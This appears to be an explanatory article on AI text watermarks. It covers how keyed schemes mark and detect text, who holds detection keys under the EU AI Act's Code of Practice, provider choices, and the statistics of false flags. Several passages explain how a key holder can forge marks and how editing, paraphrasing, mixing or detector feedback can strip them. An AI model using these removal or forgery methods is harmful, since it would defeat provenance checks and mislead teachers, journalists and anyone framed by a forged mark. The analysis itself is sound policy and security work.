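# Who should control the detection keys for AI text watermarks

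## What is a watermark detection key, and what can its holder do?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that an AI language model chooses. Readers cannot see the pattern, and a program can find it only with the detection key, the secret number that shaped it. The name "watermark" comes from papermaking. *SoK*, a survey of marks for AI-generated content (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), traces the practice to the early thirteenth century, when papermakers added wire patterns to their moulds to identify the mill that made each sheet.

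The companies that run language models, known as providers, have taken up watermarking over the past few years. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described the scheme that Google uses to mark text from its Gemini models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* announced a mark for future Claude models, and in October OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* set out that company's plans. The immediate reason is the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Supporters hope to catch machine-written coursework, trace scams and propaganda, and keep AI text out of the training data for future models.

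All of those uses require a test that needs the key, so whoever controls the key decides what anyone else can learn from the watermark. In the systems now in use, the key holder can also forge the watermark.

### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more, and at each position it computes a probability for every one of them, given the text so far. In Anthropic's example, after "The weather today was cold and", "overcast" and "grey" are quite likely and "sugary" is very unlikely. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

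Normally the randomness comes from an ordinary random number generator, and nobody keeps the numbers. A watermarking program instead uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and the last few tokens of the text and returns a number that looks random to anyone without the key. The same key and tokens always give the same number, so anyone with the key can later run the text's tokens through the function, recover the numbers, and check whether the words follow them more closely than chance would explain. This check requires neither the model nor the prompt.

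The pattern can appear only where the model had a choice of tokens. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one continuation is right, so there is no choice for the key to influence. Researchers measure this freedom as entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one dominates. Essays have high entropy, computer code has less than prose, and lists of prime numbers have almost none.

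### The green list

The easiest scheme to follow is the one that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed at the University of Maryland. In the version that uses a secret key, the program does this for every new token:

1. It feeds the preceding token, or the last few, into a pseudorandom function together with the key.
2. It uses the output to shuffle the vocabulary and cut it into a "green list" and a "red list". In the simplest setting each list holds half the tokens.
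3. It adds a fixed bonus, written δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.
4. It draws the next token from those altered probabilities. Because the preceding token has now changed, the next position gets a fresh pair of lists.

The bonus affects the choice of token most when the model is undecided. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, one green and one red. With δ = 2, the green token's odds rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability goes from 50% to 88%. If the model is instead 99.9% sure of a red token, the same bonus on all the alternatives only lowers that token's probability to about 99.3%, so the bonus rarely changes the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a harder rule that bans red tokens outright. It is simpler to analyse but damages the text, because it would block "Obama" after "Barack" whenever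 "Obama" is red.

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists from the key and counts how many tokens are green. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will land on green about half the time. A marked model lands there more often. The test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. It measures how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance predicts.

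In a 200-token passage with half the vocabulary green, about 100 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, then z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2, and a text written without the key would score that high about once in 75,000 tries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which allows about 3 false positives in 100,000, so this passage tests positive. The mark is still faint compared with those in their experiment with δ = 2, where marked passages of this length averaged about 160 green tokens, which gives a z above 8. A count of 130 suggests a weaker bonus, a lot of predictable wording or some later editing.

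The length of the text matters as much as the share of green tokens. Thirteen green tokens out of twenty is the same 65%, but z is then only 1.3, and about one in eight unmarked texts of that length would score at least that high.

The figure of one in 75,000 is the chance that unmarked text would look like this. The chance that a person wrote the passage also depends on how much of the text being tested is marked. The figure also assumes that each token is independent evidence. A human author who repeats one name forty times can collect forty green tokens from a single coincidence, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated sequence only once. Real detectors may use much looser thresholds. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI aims for a 1% false positive rate and detects about 80% of marked 200-token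 passages.

### Marks that leave the averages alone

The green-list rule slightly changes the model's probabilities, which providers dislike. An older method, now called Gumbel-max, avoids this. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, outlined it in a November 2022 lecture, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, and said that only OpenAI would know the key.

For each candidate token i, the pseudorandom function returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the model has already given the token a probability pᵢ. The program picks the token with the largest value of rᵢ raised to the power 1/pᵢ. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and r = 0.5, and another has probability 0.1 and r = 0.95. The values are about 0.46 and 0.60, so the program picks the less likely token. That token needed a very high r, which is rare. If the r values are uniformly random, the program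 picks each token with probability pᵢ, the same as without a watermark.

The watermark is detectable because winning tokens tend to have high r values. The detector recomputes these values from the text and the key and adds up −ln(1 − r) over all tokens. In unmarked text each token contributes 1 on average, so 200 tokens score about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. Marked text scores higher, and *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guaranteed excess grows in proportion to the entropy of the text.

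Schemes with this property are called "non-distortionary" because, averaged over the random seeds, each next token appears with exactly the probability the model assigned it. Any single answer still depends on the key, and plain Gumbel-max always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Google's SynthID-Text avoids this with a knockout tournament. It draws a batch of candidates from the model's probabilities, pairs them off, and uses keyed random scores to decide each match until one token is left. Claude's mark is a version of the same scheme. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, concentrates on the non-distortionary family because production systems use it.

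### One key, two jobs

In all of these schemes, the program that writes the watermark and the program that detects it share one secret key. The custody problem arises because, to test a text, the detector must work out which tokens the key favours at each position, and anyone who can do this can also write a text full of favoured tokens.

If a person had written the 200-token passage, about 100 of its tokens might be green by chance. Someone with the key could find the red tokens and replace about thirty of them with green synonyms. Each swap also changes the lists for the next position, but the forger can see the new lists and choose accordingly. The passage would then have about 130 green tokens and test positive. With less work, a forger could attach the key to another language model, one without the provider's safety rules, and have it write watermarked text from scratch. On the podcast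 AXRP (2023), interviewer Daniel Filan imagined a hostile competitor building a chatbot that says horrible things and watermarking its output as false proof that OpenAI's model said them. Aaronson agreed that a watermark can only protect against this if the key stays secret.

The key also makes the watermark easier to remove. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text in which every token is green. Changing one token can turn two positions red, its own and the next, whose lists depend on it. An editor who knows the lists can do this every time, while one who doesn't will turn one position red on average. Getting the text under z = 4 takes roughly 220 edits with the key or 440 without it. Paraphrasing the whole text with another model needs no key, so the key's main advantage to someone hiding the watermark is that more of the original wording survives.

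Cryptographers solved a similar problem for digital signatures with two keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking. In 2023 Aaronson wanted a two-key watermark but did not know how to build one. Researchers have since built watermarks based on signatures, though weaknesses have kept them out of use.

### What the key does not give

The holder of a detection key can test a text they already have, and the test shows only whether that text fits the key. The key doesn't decrypt anything, and it doesn't reveal the prompt, which the detector doesn't need. Anthropic states that neither its mark nor its key would let anyone recover information about a user, their organisation or their chats. On privacy, a watermark compares well with the obvious alternative, an archive of everything the model has written. Aaronson pointed out that searching such an archive on request could reveal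 how other people had been using the model.

One provider's key does not work on another's text. A ChatGPT essay tested with the Claude key will look like a human essay, because ChatGPT uses a different key and perhaps a different method. Even a positive result does not prove who wrote the text. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a text can carry the mark because someone asked Claude to translate or summarise it.

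These limits apply to a "zero-bit" mark, which can only be present or absent. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) uses the term for the green-list scheme. Other designs carry a message. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes marks that tie a text to a provider, a user or a single session. One way to do this is to give each customer a separate key and have the detector try them all, so that the matching key identifies the account. Every extra key gives unmarked text another chance to match. With 10,000 keys and the one-in-75,000 result from the example as the threshold, about 12% of unmarked texts would match at least one key, so the provider would have to set a much stricter threshold.

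A reader without the keys cannot tell from the text whether its watermark identifies anyone. A provider that promises its watermark does not is making a promise about how it manages its keys.

### Holding the key, running the detector, seeing the result

Public argument about "access to detection" tends to treat three powers as one, though each can belong to a different party. The first is custody of the key, which also gives its holder the power to forge the watermark. The second is running the detector, the program that uses the key, which includes choosing the threshold and deciding whose texts to test. The third is seeing the result, which may require neither of the others. For example, a newspaper that submits an article to Anthropic's detector, which is open to certain organisations in a private preview, never has the key. It has to trust the company to run the test and report the result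 correctly.

The more detail a detector returns, the more it also helps an attacker remove the watermark. Milis and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. With no access, an attacker edits without feedback. A detector that answers only yes or no shows the attacker when to stop editing. One that returns a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, shows whether each edit helped. One that returns a score for every token shows which tokens to change. A p-value is nearly as useful to an attacker as the token scores, because the attacker can delete a token, resubmit the text and work out that token's contribution from the difference. But honest users benefit from detail too. A teacher deciding whether to accuse a student would want to know if the result was borderline and which paragraphs produced it.

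### Four ways to arrange custody

If marking and detection use the same key, the provider always has a copy, because it cannot mark text without one. Arrangements for controlling the key differ in who else has a copy and who may run the detection test.

| Arrangement | Who holds the key | Who can have a text tested |
|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | The company that runs the model | The company, and anyone it lets use its detector |
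| Independent third party | The provider and a body outside both the company and the state | Anyone whom that body's rules admit |
| Government | The provider and a public agency | The agency, and others at its discretion |
| Open to everyone | Depends on the design | Anyone |

A third party or an agency may hold its copy in escrow, for use only under stated conditions such as a court order. The last row covers designs with very different risks. A provider could publish the whole key, which would let anyone forge the watermark. It could keep the key private and put a detector on a public website. It could use a split-key watermark, which marks some tokens with a published key and the rest with a secret one. Or it could adopt a publicly verifiable signature-based scheme, which lets anyone test for the watermark without being able to forge it.

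Each arrangement for controlling the key has to withstand several risks. An outsider may steal the key, and the theft would not be detectable from any text. An insider with legitimate access, such as an engineer or an official, may misuse it, and every extra copy gives more people that access.

A provider that holds the key could also lie about the test result. Filan asked Aaronson to imagine that the police find a letter that helped a terrorist and ask OpenAI whether its model wrote it. A yes would put the company in serious trouble, so if it says no, the police may doubt that it really ran the test. Phan and colleagues call this a "trust bottleneck", since outside auditors have to rely on the provider's interface or its word.

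A state may also coerce whoever holds the key. It could demand a copy, or order tests on the writings of people it dislikes. It could order the provider to start assigning each customer a separate key, and the public would see no change in the marked text.

A forger may want to frame someone, such as a provider blamed for a libel its model never wrote or a student whose own essay now tests positive. Some forgery doesn't require a key. An attacker can change one name in a watermarked paragraph, and nearly all of the evidence for the watermark will remain.

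## Who holds the keys today, and what do the rules require?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each keep the key to their own text watermark, and no law requires them to share it as long as they run a detector. European rules are the most detailed so far. One binding paragraph in the AI Act requires providers to mark their output and make it detectable. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* expands on that paragraph with measures on marking, detection, quality and testing, including rules on who may use a detector. Neither directly specifies who should hold a detection key.

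### Article 50(2)

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires any company whose AI system generates audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

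The paragraph doesn't mention watermarks or keys. It also doesn't specify who should be able to detect the mark, so a provider might argue that a mark only its own machines can find is enough.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission. National market surveillance authorities, which check products against EU law, enforce the duty. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

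### The Code of Practice

Six independent experts led the drafting of the Code under the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but it offers legal certainty. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, so signatories can rely on it across the EU. The Commission warns that providers who choose another route will have to show that their measures are adequate, and that different authorities will judge this case by case.

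The European Commission (2026) reports that 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the Code's section for providers by 18 November. In the Code, "will" marks measures that signatories must carry out, while "encouraged" and "may" mark optional ones.

For most kinds of content, the Code requires both signed metadata, a label inside the file that states where the content came from, and an invisible watermark in the content itself. Plain text that someone can copy and paste, which the Code calls free-form text, can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Very short texts are exempt, but providers must mark anything longer than 200 tokens, even though the drafters accept that the result may be less reliable than in a very long text. Providers may also log their outputs and search the logs, but logging alone doesn't satisfy the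 Code. Compliance for plain text therefore depends on a watermark and, with current methods, on a secret key.

Sub-measure 1.1.1, on metadata, requires signatories to keep their private signing keys confidential. Sub-measure 1.1.2, on watermarks, has no equivalent requirement. The closest is a general duty, in the part on detection, to follow good cybersecurity practice where uncontrolled access to the detector could compromise the watermark.

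### The form of the detector

Signatories must provide a "detection solution", meaning one or more detectors that cover every type of mark they use. Sub-measure 2.1.1 allows them to offer it in any of these forms, alone or combined:

- a public specification, ideally a standard, from which anyone can build a detector;
- software to download, such as a program or a library;
- a cloud service that users in the EU reach through an API, an interface for other programs.

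The Code does not rank these options, but for a watermark with one secret key, only the cloud service keeps the key on machines that the provider controls. A specification is no use for testing without the key, which the provider cannot safely publish. Downloadable software has to contain the key in some form, and a skilled user could probably extract it. A company with this kind of watermark therefore has little choice but to run a cloud service. Anthropic, for instance, offers its text detector as an API.

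Detection must be free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to someone who sends very large numbers of requests, if the service is expensive to run. Every provider must give free, unlimited detection to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, trusted flaggers (bodies with official status for reporting illegal content online), independent researchers, educational and research institutions, and civil society organisations.

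### Who may use it, and for how long

If members of the public may come across a system's output, they must normally be able to use the detector. Sub-measure 2.1.2 makes an exception for free-form text, where a provider may restrict access to the detector to the extent that the watermark is less reliable and robust and could give misleading results.

Even then, the provider must give access to verified expert users with a legitimate need, who are largely the same groups that get unlimited free tests. It can set access controls and safeguards. The sub-measure has no procedure for verifying applicants and no appeal for those the provider rejects, so at first the provider decides who counts as an expert.

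The restriction is also temporary and must end when more reliable and robust detectors become the state of the art. The Code gives no date or accuracy threshold for this, and the only set timetable is the AI Office's promise to review the text at least every two years.

The Code justifies the restriction by the risk of wrong results, and that reason would disappear if someone built a much more accurate detector. The security problem would remain, because an attacker could use a very accurate public detector to check reliably whether the watermark was gone. A provider that still wanted to keep its detector closed would then have to rely on the word "robust", or on the cybersecurity duty, and argue that open access would itself weaken the mark. It is unclear how the authorities would respond to that argument.

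### Signed results and deleted texts

Anyone who tests a text can ask for a digitally signed result. The signed result must include at least a timestamp, an identifier for the detector and a hash of the submitted text. A hash is a short string computed from the text that changes if the text does. A newspaper that publishes a story based on a positive result can therefore prove later what the provider reported, about which text and when.

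The signature does not prove that the result was correct. A provider that ran the test with the wrong key or lied could also sign a false result.

Sub-measure 2.1.3 protects the people who submit texts. This matters because a central detector receives the documents that somebody finds suspicious, such as a student's essay or a leaked memo. The provider may process the text only to look for the mark, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse, and must delete it immediately after the test. It may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited period for security. The Code also encourages providers, where feasible, to have users upload only a derivative that does not reveal the content. That would be hard for the watermarks now in use because the detector works on the tokens themselves.

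Zero retention makes it harder to catch someone using the detector to guide the removal of a watermark. The provider is allowed to record that an account sent fifty requests in an hour, but not to keep the submitted texts, which would show that they were all versions of one essay. Limiting the number of requests would help, and Measure 3.3 encourages such limits, but signatories cannot impose them on the expert groups. For those groups, the main defence is careful vetting before access begins.

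### When the key leaves the provider

Under Sub-measure 2.1.4, a provider may replace a detector if the new one works at least as well and still recognises content marked earlier. With a keyed watermark, the provider therefore has to keep old keys working for as long as it offers detection, which complicates changing keys after a theft.

If a provider stops offering its own detector without replacing it, for example because it has closed down, it must make the detector available to the market surveillance authorities so that they can check older content. Confidentiality and security safeguards apply. The sub-measure does not mention keys, but a detector for today's text watermarks cannot run without one. Unless the provider can seal the key inside a program or device that officials cannot open, the authorities can forge the watermark as well as detect it, which brings the dangers of state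 custody. This is the only provision in the Code that ends the provider's sole control of the key.

The handover may also be difficult in practice. The Code doesn't require escrow, so there may be no copy of the key outside the company when it fails. The duty then falls on a business that may have no engineers left and whose administrators may not know the key exists.

While a provider is operating, authorities have a weaker power under Measure 4.4. They can make a reasoned request for a signatory's compliance documents and for access to its marking and detection solutions, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever they learn. Access is not the same as receiving a copy of the key, but the measure covers the marking system, which uses the key on every token, and doesn't define how much access authorities get.

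Two other parts of the Code could change who holds the keys without involving the state. First, a signatory may buy its marking and detection from a specialist company. The signatory stays responsible for the result, but the supplier may hold the key under an ordinary commercial contract.

The other is the deadline for interoperability. When each company has a separate key, a reader who suspects a text is AI-generated has to ask every provider. Under Measure 3.4, signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common interface that routes each query to the right detector, add a publicly readable signpost to the content that shows which detector to use, form a consortium that runs a shared detector, or use another solution that works comparably well.

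With a common interface or a signpost, each key stays with its current holder. A consortium could also let its members keep their keys and pass every query on to them. Collecting the keys on one server would be faster, but a single theft could then compromise the watermarks of several companies. The Code requires safeguards for confidential technical information in a shared detector but does not rule out pooling the keys.

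### Anthropic marks everywhere and tests for a few

Providers have made different choices within these rules. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, both in its own products and in Claude on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Claude models launched since 2 August have had it from the start, and the company has been adding it to older ones.

Those cloud platforms complicate the idea that Anthropic "alone" has the key. Marking text requires the key or numbers derived from it, so one or the other must be present wherever Claude writes text, including in data centres that other companies own. Anthropic's help page does not explain how the company protects them there or whether each platform has its own key.

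Detection is in private preview, and organisations apply through a form and Anthropic decides who gets access. The eligible groups closely follow the Code's list: regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with the Act can also apply. In early September Anthropic offered this only to "select" enterprises, but by November it had removed that word from the page. The company says it plans to widen access further.

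Watermarking is global, but the Code only obliges signatories to make detection available in the EU. A teacher in Brazil may receive essays with Claude's watermark in them, but Anthropic decides whether the teacher's school gets access to detection.

Claude attaches signed metadata to images and other supported files under the C2PA industry standard, and anyone can check it with Anthropic's free Content Checker. Anthropic can make this tool public because the metadata uses ordinary digital signatures, which people can verify without being able to produce them. With the text watermarks now in use, the key that detects a watermark can also be used to produce one, and Anthropic's August announcement describes testing for the watermark "using our key".

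### OpenAI marks in Europe and offers the rest a switch

OpenAI came to text watermarking later, having shelved an earlier plan in 2024. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that OpenAI's watermarking efforts still centred on images and audio. On 5 October OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, which it planned to turn on over the following weeks for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex. API customers in any country can switch it on for certain models, but it is off by default. Rijo quotes OpenAI as saying that a regional start gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

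So an essay that ChatGPT wrote for a student in Chicago will normally carry no watermark for OpenAI's key to detect, while one that Claude wrote for the same student would carry a watermark.

Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use OpenAI's text detector, and in the first phase the company decides case by case. The tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal the prompt. OpenAI says it keeps the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, and the Code permits a restriction on the same ground. Anyone can use OpenAI's verification tool for pictures and sound, however.

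In an interview in the Chinese newspaper report *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), Xiang Li of the University of Pennsylvania, first author on the textGrain paper, explained the method with an example. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Under half of the possible keys, "warm" gets a 70% chance, and under the other half it gets 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, so a reader without the key sees nothing odd. Any one key favors one of the words, but the choice is still partly random, unlike in plain Gumbel-max. OpenAI's researchers measure how much of the model's randomness the watermark uses up and set a limit on it. A higher limit gives a stronger signal and less varied text.

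OpenAI promised in October to release textGrain as open source and to add detail to its technical report within weeks. The code does not seem to have come out by early December. But outsiders can evidently run some version of the method, because the French AI company Mistral included textGrain in a comparison it published on 2 December.

Releasing the code would let researchers check OpenAI's accuracy figures, look for weaknesses and mark the output of their own models. They still could not test whether ChatGPT wrote a given text, because that requires OpenAI's key, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the company will publish it. Cryptographers have long preferred to keep the key secret and make the code public, on the principle that a system should stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key.

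### Google and Mistral

Google has watermarked text from the Gemini app since 2024 and has released the code of its method, SynthID Text, so any developer can use it with their own keys. The release does not include the keys for Gemini. In July, Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google would sign, which commits it to giving verified expert users a way to test text. The digital agency Opace reviewed the providers' own pages on 30 October and found that Google's public checker accepts images, video and audio but not text.

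Google has been open about its watermarking method for far longer than OpenAI, but an ordinary reader can't find out from either company whether a suspicious paragraph is watermarked.

Mistral's 2 December post, *Keyrings and TextOrca*, describes a watermark that uses many keys instead of one, grouped into sets called keyrings. The system picks a keyring for each request without disclosing which. This is meant to restore the variety that plain Gumbel-max loses. Mistral tested up to 64 keyrings of eight keys each.

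This gives whoever holds the keys a larger secret to guard. The detector has to recognise text from any of the keyrings, so a thief who stole just one keyring could probably forge text that tests positive.

### Rules outside the EU

Elsewhere, lawmakers have mostly written marking rules with deepfakes in mind, and plain text gets much lighter treatment.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users, and its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and give the public a free tool to detect it. Unlike the Code, the Act makes no exception for expert users. It does not cover text, for which public detection is hard.

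In February 2026, India amended its rules for online intermediaries to require labels and embedded metadata for synthetic audio, images and video. The amendment, too, leaves out plain text.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, do cover text. They require a visible notice on AI-written text from services such as chatbots and a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Text copied out of a file loses the hidden label, and there is no detection key to test it with. The measures rely partly on records instead. Users may ask for a copy without the visible notice, but the provider must then keep a log of the request for at least six months.

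## How far can a detection result be believed?

A detector can miss a watermark or report one in text that has none. Whoever runs the detector can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

### What the tests have found

OpenAI reports that its detector finds 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) in psychology texts, with a 1% false positive rate. At the same false positive rate, it finds about 95% of passages twice as long. Rijo reports that the company described detection rates for mathematics as "substantially lower", as one would expect of low-entropy text. Good results in one language may not carry over to another. In the interview with 樊, Xiang Li said that settings tuned on English text need retuning for Chinese.

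Editing makes a watermark harder to detect. OpenAI's detector found 92% of watermarked 400-token passages when they were unedited, 66% after a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after a quarter were replaced.

Replacing a quarter of the tokens at random destroys much more than a quarter of the evidence, because each change also affects the positions that follow it. If a scheme reads the previous four tokens at each position, a position keeps its evidence only when its own token and those four all survive. This happens at 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of positions.

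*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), which the European Commission published in May, reported much better results. It tested six green-list watermarks on two small open models, also at a 1% false positive rate. The detectors found 96% to 100% of 200-token passages and 83% to 96% of 50-token ones. After synonyms replaced half the words, detection ranged from 48% to 99.5%. Unigram, which held up best, uses the same green list at every position, so changing one word does not affect the evidence at the next.

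Puccetti offers these numbers only as an illustration. Green-list schemes shift the model's probabilities, which can leave a stronger signal than the non-distortionary schemes that large providers prefer. The test models were also much weaker than today's commercial ones, and their next words were probably less predictable, which allows a stronger watermark.

Mistral's December test used a stricter threshold of 0.1%. Its detector, TextOrca, found 91–95% of marked 256-token outputs, more than comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain. OpenAI had earlier found that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried. Each company's method did well in its own tests, and outsiders can't repeat either company's tests on the live systems without the keys. Mistral also ran TextOrca on text carrying Meta's TextSeal watermark and found more of it than TextSeal's official detector did. The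 detection rate therefore depends on the detector as well as the watermark, and a provider can improve detection later without changing how it marks text.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that editing can hide textGrain from every possible test in cases where a Gumbel-max watermark would still be detectable. Their result describes how detection behaves as texts get longer, the surviving share of marked tokens shrinks and the model's word choices become more predictable. In a 10,000-token text where the model's most likely token had a probability of about 90% each time, ignoring constant factors, textGrain becomes undetectable when fewer than about 10% of the tokens still carry the mark, and Gumbel-max when fewer than about 3% do. If the model has many plausible tokens to choose from throughout, the two limits are the same.

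The difference comes from textGrain's use of a table with a fixed number of columns, through which the key influences each choice. Keeping some randomness in the model's answers doesn't by itself cause the loss, since Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built a toy scheme that keeps as much randomness and remains detectable.

Researchers disagree about whether any watermark can survive determined editing. Puccetti cites a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that, under assumptions that seemed reasonable, an attacker can remove any watermark and keep the text's meaning. A year later, Harel-Canada and colleagues tried the attack and found that watermarks can withstand it in practice.

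### How many flagged essays carry a mark?

Suppose a university tests 10,000 essays, of which 100 carry a watermark. Its detector flags 80% of the watermarked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 80 watermarked essays and 99 unmarked ones, so about 45% of the flagged essays carry a watermark.

If 1,000 of the essays carry a watermark, the same detector flags 800 of them and 90 others, so 90% of its flags are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is

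πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of essays that are marked, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate.

A positive result multiplies by d/f the odds that a text is marked, and d/f is 80 in this example. If one essay in a hundred is marked, the odds rise from 1:99 to 80:99. If a teacher already had good reason to think the odds were even, perhaps because the essay cites books that do not exist, a positive result raises them to 80:1. The case is therefore much stronger against a student whom the teacher already had grounds to suspect than against one whom a mass screening picked out.

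Laboratory tests can hide this effect. Half the texts in Puccetti's test set were AI-generated, and with that mix about 99% of a good detector's flags are right. Puccetti also suggests that an accessible interface might report a result such as "a 95% likelihood that it was created through Generative AI". A watermark detector cannot calculate that from the text alone, because the answer depends on what share of the submitted texts carry a mark.

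At a 1% false positive rate, a student who hands in forty unwatermarked essays during a degree has a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Even that rate is unlikely to be good enough for education, according to *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide from the Washington think tank Brookings.

### One threshold for accusing, another for counting

A university could instead accept only one false positive in 100,000 unmarked essays. It would then expect about 0.1 wrong flags among 9,900 unmarked essays, or one in every ten batches of this size, but the detector would miss more marked essays. As a rough estimate, if the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that finds 80% of marked essays at a 1% false positive rate would find only about 14% at one in 100,000.

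| Marked essays among 10,000 | False positive rate | Detection rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 80% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | about 14% | 14 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 14% | 140 | 0.1 | over 99.9% |

The detection rate falls less with longer texts and better detectors. On the same assumption, OpenAI's 95% for 400-token passages would fall to about 39%, and Mistral's 91–95% to between 55% and 70%. Puccetti notes that providers with heavy traffic may want a false-positive rate as low as one in a million.

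The strict threshold suits accusations, because a wrong flag harms a particular person while a missed essay leaves the university where it would have been without a detector. The loose one suits statistics. A researcher who wants to know how much of a collection is marked does not need to know which texts are, and can correct for the expected errors:

marked share = (share flagged − f) / (d − f).

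In the first example, the detector flags 1.79% of the essays, nearly double the true figure. Calculating (1.79 − 1)/(80 − 1) gives the correct 1%.

The correction works only if the researcher knows the real detection rate. Suppose 1,000 of the essays are marked but the students have reworded them, so the detector finds 17% of them instead of 80%. It flags 170 marked essays and 90 unmarked ones. The formula, which still uses 80%, gives a marked share of 2% when the true share is 10%, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

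### What a positive result leaves open

So far, a "right" flag has meant only that the text carries the watermark. Anthropic warns that translated and summarised texts can carry it, and *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that proofread texts can too. If a student asks Claude to proofread their own essay, Claude generates the returned text token by token, so all of it can carry the mark. The AI Act exempts standard editing such as grammar correction from the marking duty, but Anthropic marks it anyway because the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude corrected from text it drafted.

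Suppose that 30 of the 100 marked essays in the first example were the students' own work, proofread by an AI system. The detector would correctly flag about 24 of them as watermarked, and only 56 of the 179 flagged essays would be machine-written. A stricter threshold wouldn't help these 30 students, because their essays do carry the watermark.

Quotation causes the same problem. A news article that reproduces several paragraphs of a chatbot's answer to criticise it may test positive. Software that only changes a document's headings or file type generates no new sentences, so it probably adds no watermark.

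OpenAI also says a positive result can't establish how much of the text a human wrote, who owns the copyright or is legally responsible, or whether the text's claims are true. Li explained that the detector checks only how the words relate to the key, not which ideas in the text matter. In Li's view, a result can be a reason to start a human review but can't settle who wrote the text.

### What a negative result leaves open

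A negative result is even weaker evidence. The text may be too short, or someone may have reworded or translated it. The model that generated it may be older than the watermark or come from a different provider.

Mixing a watermarked passage with unmarked text can hide the watermark even if the passage is unedited. A 200-token green-list paragraph with 160 green tokens scores z = 8.5 when tested alone. If a student pastes it into an essay with 1,800 tokens of their own, half of them green by chance, the whole essay has 1,060 green tokens out of 2,000. It scores only 2.7 and tests negative at the z = 4 threshold. Testing the essay in ten pieces would find the paragraph, but with a 1% false positive rate per piece, nearly 10% of unmarked essays would have at least one flagged piece.

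Open-weight models leave the largest gap in detection. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can run it on their own computer and control the software that picks each word. Providers add their watermarks at this step, so the user can leave them out. Puccetti lists DeepSeek and Mistral among the companies that have released such models, and judges several of these models comparable to closed ones. Developers can instead build a watermark into the model's weights, as Puccetti recommends, but that signal is weaker, and retraining the model can remove it.

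Anyone who plans to deceive can easily avoid the watermark. Li expects textGrain to catch mainly people who copy and paste AI text without changing it. Those flagged may therefore include few careful cheats and many people who had nothing to hide, such as those who had AI proofread their own work.

For the same reasons, an innocent person can't use a negative result as a defence. Moving the key to a regulator, a university or the public would not change any of this.

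### Contesting a result

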